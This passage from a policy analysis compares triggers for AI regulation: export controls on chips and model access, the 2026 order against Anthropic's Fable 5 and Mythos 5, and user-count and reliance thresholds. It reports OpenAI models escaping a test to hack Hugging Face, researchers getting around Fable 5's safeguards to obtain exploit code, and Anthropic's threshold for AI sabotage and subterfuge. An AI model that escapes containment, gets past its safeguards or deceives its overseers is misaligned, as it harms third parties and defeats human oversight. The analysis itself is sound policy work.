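The main objection to using release as a trigger is that it comes too late. By then, someone may have stolen the weights, employees may have misused the model, or the model may have caused harm during testing. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

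That threshold is high. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A hack that injured nobody and cost a company a few million dollars would usually not fit any of these categories.

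After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Among other changes, it wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the state sued the company. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. So a state can at least try to hold a company responsible for its conduct before release, but a lawsuit after an incident does much less to prevent harm than a duty that applies before testing starts.

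The usual reply is that earlier events are harder to observe and enforce. The press reported the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex five days after the date on the system card. Outsiders could not have made such a complaint about a model that only OpenAI's staff knew existed. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's main definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These aims can conflict, because a planned training run gives earlier notice than a release but is harder to verify.

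This reply is convincing for public reports, which are most useful when outsiders can check them against a model, but it is much weaker for security. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each month of stealing a model's weights, and the company uses the model internally for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The thieves then have about a 6% chance of succeeding before any safeguards triggered by release take effect. California partly accounts for this by requiring large developers' frameworks to cover the security of unreleased weights.

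Even a public report can come too late if the developer lets people download the weights. SB 53 allows the developer to publish the report and the weights together. If a reader finds a serious mistake in the risk assessment the next day, the developer can correct the report but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. For these models, it would be better to require the report a few weeks before release, while the developer can still respond to objections.

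## Export controls on chips, weights and model access

Export controls are triggered when an item is transferred to another country or a foreign person, even if the public never gets access to it. The United States has applied them to the chips that companers use to train models, for a time (on paper) to the weights of finished models, and in June 2026 to access to two models already on the market. Chip controls take effect before anyone has trained a model with the chips, so they cannot depend on what a particular model can do. Access controls can take a model's capabilities into account only if officials have evidence about the model, and officials published no such evidence in June.

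### How a transfer triggers a duty

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its public control list describes items by their technical features, so a company can usually work out for itself whether its product is listed. An exporter needs a government licence to send a listed item to certain destinations or buyers.

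Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule, so an engineer in Seattle might need a licence to show a controlled design to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, but not to one with a green card.

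BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately and may cover transfers that the published rules allow. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before announcing broader restrictions.

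The rules also exclude published material, meaning information and software that anyone can obtain. If model weights were on the control list, a company might need a licence to send them to one bank in Brazil but not to post them online for anyone to download.

### Chips built to fit the limits

The main measure of a chip in these rules is its total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

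The bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent each number. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, so the result is the same at either precision. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 148 × 16 = 2,368.

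The first limits, in October 2022, restricted sales to China of chips that reached 4,800 on this measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a link speed of 400 GB/s. It later reduced the link speed of the H100 as well and called the result the H800. DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

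In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed limit, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added limits on "performance density", a chip's total processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres, so that companies could not avoid the main limit by combining many small, powerful chips. A chip with a total processing performance between 1,600 and 2,400 needed a licence if its density was at least 3.2, and a chip at 2,400 or above needed one if its density was at least 1.6. The H20 had a total of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so another 32 points of total performance would have brought it under control.

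| Chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | about 900 | 6,000 |

The H20 was weak only on the measure the rule used. Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can read stored data, is higher than the H100's. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching the weights from memory than calculating with them. The H20 was therefore much less of a handicap for running models than for training them, and running them matters more as developers shift compute towards it. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. By August,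 the government had agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

The government then raised the limits. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. In January, BIS (2026) published a rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 in total processing performance and 6,500 GB/s in memory bandwidth, if the sale meets certain conditions. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the MI325X's total processing performance as 20,800, about 1% under the limit. AMD had launched the chip before the rule existed, so in this case the government set the limit to fit the chip.

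The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. The government had changed its view of which sales served American interests, though the chip was still just as useful for training powerful models. Case-by-case review also gives officials a lot of discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

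### Renting chips across a border

A limit on individual chips does not cap a buyer's total compute. About 67,000 H20s have the same theoretical peak speed as 10,000 H200s, although they need more power and are harder to coordinate. A company can also rent chips that it could not import. If a Chinese company rented 10,000 H200s in Malaysia and ran them at 40% of their peak speed, it could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 29 days without any chip entering China.

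BIS (2026) announced a rule against this kind of arrangement in November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Together with older rules, it means that companies now generally need a licence to supply advanced chips:

- to China, with case-by-case review for chips below the January limits and a presumption of denial above them;
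- to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips go, a requirement that BIS (2026) restated in May;
- for data centres that provide "significant" compute to such companies;
- to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers that have American headquarters or an American ultimate parent.

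*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the five named countries have a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted elsewhere. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get licences.

The data-centre rule addresses the concern more directly than a rule about shipping, because it covers who uses the chips. It is also harder to enforce, because finding out who ultimately controls a data centre's customer is more difficult than inspecting a shipment. The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to check for direct and indirect ownership. A Chinese developer could still work through a start-up that it funds but does not own, or rent a modest amount from each of ten data centres so that none of them provides a "significant" share.

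### Weights and the strongest published model

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the first American export rule to cover weights. It applied to closed weights, which the developer keeps private, if training used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies could not export such weights to arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. In the rest of the world, only companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allies could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

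Cloud companies were also supposed to ask foreign customers who trained models on American-controlled machines whether they intended to export the models, and to apply for a licence if necessary, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

Unusually, the rule let a capability stop counting. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the strongest published one, even if the closed model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a company had a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a competitor published a more powerful one. The company could then export its own weights without a licence, even though its model had not changed. The competitor could be in any country, so a Chinese developer could have loosened an American control by publishing a strong enough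 model.

The exemption makes sense for a rule meant to keep technology from adversaries, because withholding a model achieves little if they can download a better one. But the release of a better model does not make the closed one less dangerous, so the exemption would be a poor reason to end other duties, such as testing. Comparing overall power can also be misleading, because a published model might be better at most tasks while the closed one remained much better at finding software flaws. Comparing the models separately for each dangerous capability would solve this but require a lot more testing. By contrast, California's SB 53 excludes risks from publicly available information but does not count other AI models as a public source.

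The rule controlling model weights took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance generally due on 15 May (Hogan Lovells, 2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS stopped enforcing it. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that Commerce did not formally repeal the rule until late 2026, in the same action that set the terms for the five named countries. So when the government decided in June 2026 that two American models were too risky for foreigners to use, it was not enforcing any entry for model weights on its control list.

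### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing before release. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, for defending their software.

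Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The report reached the government. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

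At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Lutnick. It required a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

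A second letter, on 26 June, let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained under export control. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This order is reasonable if the main concern was who could use the underlying ability, since the government could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

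The controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. DW reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

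### What the bypass showed

Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If these results are right, the bypass revealed a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards but no special capability. An export control on Anthropic's models also could not stop anyone from using Kimi for the same work.

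These results come from the company affected by the order, and they cover only what the Amazon researchers demonstrated. They do not rule out someone using the bypass, or a variation on it, to get more dangerous help. The underlying model could do much more than find simple flaws, which is why Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks describing the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. The government has published no evidence for that description, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had seen something worse or interpreted the same demonstration differently.

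Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the factual basis for the requirement. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested those models to the same standard, and what would make it lift the requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The department could have answered these questions in advance by stating a threshold. Instead, it made a determination about two named models in its June letter and published no threshold that another developer could apply to its own models.

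Kessler told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body, was responsible for such assessments. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence decisions normally involve. This allows the government to act within hours, but it also means fewer people check the evidence before a letter takes effect.

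Anthropic and the government developed a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the safeguard also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A narrower order could have required this safeguard and left the rest of the service running. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a statutory agency that could choose among such measures. The agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours, impose a temporary remedy proportionate to the risk, and issue a written determination within 30 days.

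### Whether remote access is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds on which the June letter relied. One is a provision of the 2018 act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item going to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an awkward basis for an order that covers every foreign person, including Canadians.

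The government also had to show that letting someone use the models was an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government could control: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. That could have stopped some of the researchers best able to fix the safeguards from working on them.

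Customers do receive a model's outputs, and some of these might count as controlled "technology", which the law defines to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items. Working attack code might qualify. On this theory the government could restrict dangerous answers, but a recipe or a corrected spreadsheet would not be a controlled export. The letter named whole models and did not identify any controlled items that their outputs would help to make.

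BIS's past positions on access favour Anthropic's customers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls if the customer received no controlled technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 users receive answers to their questions but never see the weights, the architecture or the code. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and this suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

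The government would probably reply that access can amount to a release because of distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. A foreign laboratory could acquire much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review argues by analogy that the possibility of distillation should not make every answer a controlled release. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

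The distillation argument supports limits on suspicious groups of accounts, but it hardly supports a ban on an individual customer, such as a Canadian programmer. If a useful training set needs five billion tokens of answers, one customer who receives 100,000 tokens a day would take about 137 years to collect it, while 10,000 coordinated accounts, each at the same rate, would take five days.

The exclusion for published material is a further problem for the government because it covers material that is sold, as long as anyone can buy it. If access to Fable 5 released the model's technology, Anthropic had arguably published that technology by selling access to the general public. Harvard Law Review considers the exclusion a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence would be weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. The government could also answer that customers never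 receive the software itself.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued the US government. It argued that no entry on the control list covers access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no court has decided these questions.

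BIS's power to restrict models may still influence companies. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that companies now understand that BIS can use it if they bypass the voluntary procedure in the June executive order. As a more predictable option, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that concern it and publish them under a temporary category of the control list. Developers would then have a threshold to test against, though BIS would still need to establish that access to a model is an export.

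### Publication and copying

A developer could avoid any future control on weights by publishing them, because published weights are excluded. This exclusion protects open research and free expression, and few companies would give away a valuable model just to escape a licence. But for a developer that already intends to publish, it removes the control when the risk of misuse is greatest. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only at the right chokepoints.

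Distillation avoids a control on weights less visibly, because the weights never move. A foreign laboratory can collect an American model's answers through accounts in several countries and train its own model on them at home. To block its access in time, the American developer must recognise that the accounts are connected, which export officials are poorly placed to do. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot keep frontier AI from spreading. For weights and answers, the ease of copying supports their argument.

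Chips are harder to copy than weights, but controlling them does more to limit how many copies of a model someone can run than whether they can run it at all. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes and fit in the memory of five H200s. A small group could obtain that many, whereas running 10,000 copies at once would take about 50,000 chips. An export control might therefore slow a campaign that needs thousands of copies working together, but it would do little to stop an attacker who needs only one.

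## Number of users and degree of reliance

An attacker may need only one copy of a model to cause harm, but other harms grow with the number of people who use the model or the importance of the work that depends on it. A rule aimed at those harms can treat a capability as present once use or reliance reaches a certain level. A model may then trigger the rule years after release without having changed.

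### Harms that grow with use

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. Röttger and colleagues think the main risk from reach is bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against a certain policy hardly matters if it has a thousand users, but if it has 50 million and changes the minds of one in 200, those 250,000 people could decide a close election. The model doesn't have to be especially capable to have this effect. Röttger and colleagues believe such harms are less severe than the worst that a frontier model might cause, but are almost certainly happening already. They infer that the harms are happening from how widely people use chatbots, and their examples are hypothetical.

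Shared use can also make many users' systems fail at once. Suppose ten banks each rely on an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the systems are separate and fail independently, the chance that at least five fail on the same day is about one in 41 million. If all ten banks use the same model and the fault is in the model, the chance is 1%. Each bank's system fails equally often in both cases, so testing one bank's system would not reveal the difference. A company also gains market power as use grows, since it can more easily raise prices or change its terms when its customers would find it expensive to leave.

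User counts are a poor trigger for duties meant to prevent catastrophic misuse. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability was evident when only about 50 partners had access, far fewer than any user threshold in EU or California law. Having more users makes it more likely that one is an attacker, but that attacker may have access before the count is high enough to trigger a duty.

### Business users under the AI Act

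Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the number of registered end-users among the criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold, but gives no figure for it. For business users, it presumes a high impact on the internal market once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the Union. Reaching that number does not by itself put a model in the stricter class, because the Commission still has to designate it.

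The threshold of 10,000 businesses is low. It is about 0.03% of the EU's roughly 30 million businesses, and a sole trader counts as much as a hospital chain. The words "made available to" may make the threshold even easier to meet. Read literally, they mean that a model meets it on the day a cloud company adds the model to a catalogue open to 50,000 registered European businesses, even if only 300 of them ever use it.

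It is less clear that wide use alone can justify designation. Recital 111 says that a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. But Article 3(65), which, unlike the recital, is binding, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The provider of a widely used model that lacks such capabilities could therefore object to designation. The Commission could answer that Annex XIII, which is also binding, refers to capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

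Designation would also bring some duties that do little to address the risks of wide use. For example, protecting the weights from theft does not make a model's answers less biased. Röttger and colleagues found that the four risks singled out in the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice all came from frontier capabilities, but they thought most of the duties were general enough to also cover bias.

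### ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, has a much higher threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of the population. Services that the Commission designates as above this threshold must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, elections and users' mental well-being. They must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, according to Search Engine Journal.

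OpenAI publishes a figure every six months for ChatGPT's search feature.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 11.2 million | 25% |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 92% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 268% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 354% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 412% |

Search Engine Land reported the first two figures, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. OpenAI published the first figure above the threshold on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. That figure did not trigger any of the extra duties, because it was unclear whether a chatbot counted as a search engine. A Commission spokesperson said language models would be assessed "case-by-case" (TechRepublic's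 *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act*). The Commission hoped to finish its assessment of ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026 (Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). It designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, 313 days after OpenAI published the figure. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

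The real delay was probably longer. The 41.3 million figure is an average over six months in which use grew fast, so the monthly number of users had very likely passed 45 million by March 2025, about 17 months before the designation.

In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that search users are only some of ChatGPT's users, since the chat function often answers without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the functions, so it is uncertain how far the new duties cover ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including it, because OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems". They also think the designation makes it more plausible that the EU will treat OpenAI as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, its law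 on the market power of large platforms, though OpenAI would have to meet further tests.

These duties attach to the service, so OpenAI cannot avoid them by replacing the model behind it. But the Commission did not have to find that ChatGPT could do anything more dangerous than answer questions from the web.

### California's one-million threshold

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to offer tools for detecting AI-made images, video and audio, and to mark such content with its origin. When the act became operative in August 2026, it applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains. On 30 September the state enacted SB 1000, which removed this threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The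 act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, with some exemptions.

A user threshold was a poor fit for this duty because a fake video from a generator with 5,000 users can reach millions of people who have never used it. Röttger and colleagues exclude such indirect exposure from their definition of reach, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count as a user of every major model. This exclusion makes the definition workable for bias in chatbots, but it leaves out most of the people a fake deceives.

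### Who counts as a user

Recital 77 of the Digital Services Act, discussed in Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, defines a user as anyone who engages with the service at least once in the period, with or without an account. Companies should count a person who uses both the app and the website only once where possible, and they may leave out bots. They do not have to track individuals, so some figures are very rough. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* page uses survey data to estimate that its AI chat service had 0.6 million EU users a month, give or take 618,000. That is precise enough for a service so far below the threshold of 45 million, but a similar percentage error would make a count near the threshold useless.

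The period over which users are counted also matters. *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* refers to "monthly visitors or users" without specifying which month or whether these people must be in California. An earlier draft, *CA SB942*, used the average over the preceding 12 months. Suppose a service starts with 200,000 users and gains another 200,000 each month. It passes a million users in its sixth month, but its 12-month average, counting the months before launch as zero, passes a million only in the eleventh.

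Counting a model's users is harder than counting a service's users, because many people reach a model through another company's product. The developer may see only one account for a customer that has millions of users. Röttger and colleagues propose that every company above some minimum size that offers access to a model report its number of monthly users of that model to the authority, which would add up the figures. They reject downloads and online mentions as substitutes because these don't show how many people use a model, and surveys because people rarely know which version they are using.

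Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect, which is probably right for a model far from the threshold, but it can matter for a model near it. Suppose a developer has 30 million users of its own, another company's chatbot brings the same model to 20 million, and 8 million people use both. The reported total would be 50 million when the model has only 42 million users, so it would wrongly be counted as over a threshold of 45 million. Röttger and colleagues sensibly suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the threshold, since nobody yet knows how users are spread across models.

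### Reliance in Anthropic's policy

A model may have few users even when a great deal depends on it. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misaligned AI combines capability with usage. The entry covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. It applies only if these conditions together make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

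A company can therefore reach this threshold by using an existing model differently. Suppose a model drafts code in January and engineers review it line by line. By June, the company lets the same model approve its own code and write the tests used to judge its successor. The threshold might apply in June but not in January, even though the weights are the same. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies and perhaps later in government, where an office of 200 people could meet it without coming near any threshold based on number of users.

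In response, Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will describe its systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument can rely on what the models are unable to do. Later it will probably need restrictions on access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive. A company could drop back below the threshold by taking away a model's access, but not if the threshold were based on capability alone.

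Anthropic does not specify how to measure heavy reliance. One possible measure is how well an organisation would cope without the model. Suppose a tax office's model handles 10,000 cases a day and its staff can handle 400 by hand. After a five-day outage, the backlog would be 48,000 cases, which the staff would need 120 working days to clear by hand, even if no new cases arrived. Another measure is the share of the model's decisions that a person checks before they take effect.

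### The argument from the pace of adoption

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes a longer case for this view, and cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

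If this view is right, it gives some support to usage triggers. When a harm comes from how institutions use AI, adoption is a more direct sign of it than a test score, and when adoption is slow, regulators have time to measure it. But Kapoor and colleagues do not propose such triggers, and part of their argument weighs against them. They want society to become more resilient to AI's risks, and a hospital, for example, has to plan for a model's failure before it depends on the model. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available.

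The best objection is that attackers don't face the same bottlenecks. A criminal with working attack code doesn't need the budget, staff training and legal approval that a hospital needs before it can use a new model. AI developers can also use their own models long before release. Even ordinary adoption can outpace regulators, as it did when the number of ChatGPT search users rose from a quarter of the EU threshold to more than two and a half times the threshold in a year. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly reply that trying a chatbot is very different from reorganising a hospital around one, but that difference is a reason to measure reliance instead of counting users.

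Wide use also makes some remedies risky, because withdrawing a model that hospitals depend on could harm patients. Usage triggers therefore suit duties that a company can carry out while the service keeps running, such as audits, backup plans and access for researchers.

### Ways to stay below a usage threshold

A company with 100 million European users could divide its service into products with 40, 35 and 25 million users, each below the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. Offering the same service at several web addresses would not work, because recital 77 treats them as one service. Users of separate services are harder to count together. DuckDuckGo, for instance, reports users of its search engine and its AI chat separately, though the combined total would still be far below the threshold. If a rule counts users per model, a company could spread them over several versions.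 Regulators could prevent this by adding up the users of all versions from the same pre-training run, which the Commission already treats as one model.

When a developer sells through resellers, its records may not show how many users it has. If ten cloud companies each offer a model to 2,000 different European businesses, the developer may have only ten customers while 20,000 businesses have access. Annex XIII does not specify who must make the model available, so the European Commission could count all 20,000. The Commission already treats supply through cloud services or other companies' applications as a way of placing a model on the market. It would still need the resellers' figures, so there is good reason to require reports from them too.

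Companies can also choose a favourable way to count users. Suppose a chatbot records 48 million monthly users, of whom 2 million are bots and another 3 million send a single request. Excluding both groups lowers the total to 43 million. Röttger and colleagues would exclude people who send only one request, so this choice is defensible, but it should be written into the rule in advance. The Digital Services Act at least allows the Commission to use information other than the company's own figure.

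A company could also cap access just below the threshold, perhaps by closing registration at 44 million. This would somewhat limit the harm from bias, but existing users could still become more dependent on the service. Roblox, a gaming platform, declared 46.6 million users, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026), so turning away a small share of them might have kept it out of the stricter class. Under the Digital Services Act, a service that the Commission has already designated can leave that class only after a full year below the threshold.

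An organisation could try to avoid a threshold based on reliance by keeping an old system nominally running and arguing that it does not depend on the model. A regulator could check this claim by having the organisation switch the model off for a day and record which work stops.

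## One model under all the rules, and ways to combine triggers

Most of these rules apply to only one part of a model's life, so it is easiest to compare them by following a single model through all of them. Heron is an invented model from a Californian company with annual revenue of $2 billion. The company trained each of its earlier models with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

- **1 February 2027:** the company commits chips and money to a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
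- **1 March to 30 June:** it trains Heron at a steady pace on its own chips in Texas.
- **1 May:** halfway through training, Heron breaks into several well-defended test networks. The company expects the finished model to reach the level that OpenAI's framework calls High in cybersecurity, but rules out Critical.
- **1 July:** staff start using Heron, partly for large-scale autonomous research.
- **1 November:** twenty American partners get a preview, including a bank in New York.
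- **1 December:** the company releases Heron to everyone, in Europe as well.

The table assumes that the rules stay as they were in December 2026, that the company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and that it follows the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the same time. If training runs at a steady pace, Heron passes 10²⁵ FLOP after six days and 10²⁶ FLOP after 61 days.

| Rule | Date of first duty | First duty | Later duties |
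|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 15 February | Notify the Commission that Heron will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate and secure Heron from 7 March; send a full report by 1 December |
| California, SB 53 | 1 March | Publish and follow a safety framework | Summaries of risk from internal use from about 1 October; public report on 1 November |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 1 May at the earliest | Assess and reduce risk, if the act applies | The same, for as long as it applies |
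| Google's policy | 1 May | Assess how close Heron is to a critical level and plan a response | Full assessment before 1 November |
| OpenAI's policy | 1 May | Start work on safeguards | Safeguards in place by 1 July if Heron counts as an important agent, otherwise by 1 November |
| Anthropic's policy | 1 July | Cover Heron in the next Risk Report | Separate analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk |
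| New York, RAISE Act | Before 1 November | Register with the state | Public report on 1 November, then quarterly summaries |
| US Executive Order 14409 | None | None, but the company can give the government access from 2 October | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | After the Commission designates the service | Assess and reduce risks to users | Audits and data access for researchers |
| US export controls | The day a letter from BIS arrives | Get a licence for whatever the letter covers | Whatever the licence requires |

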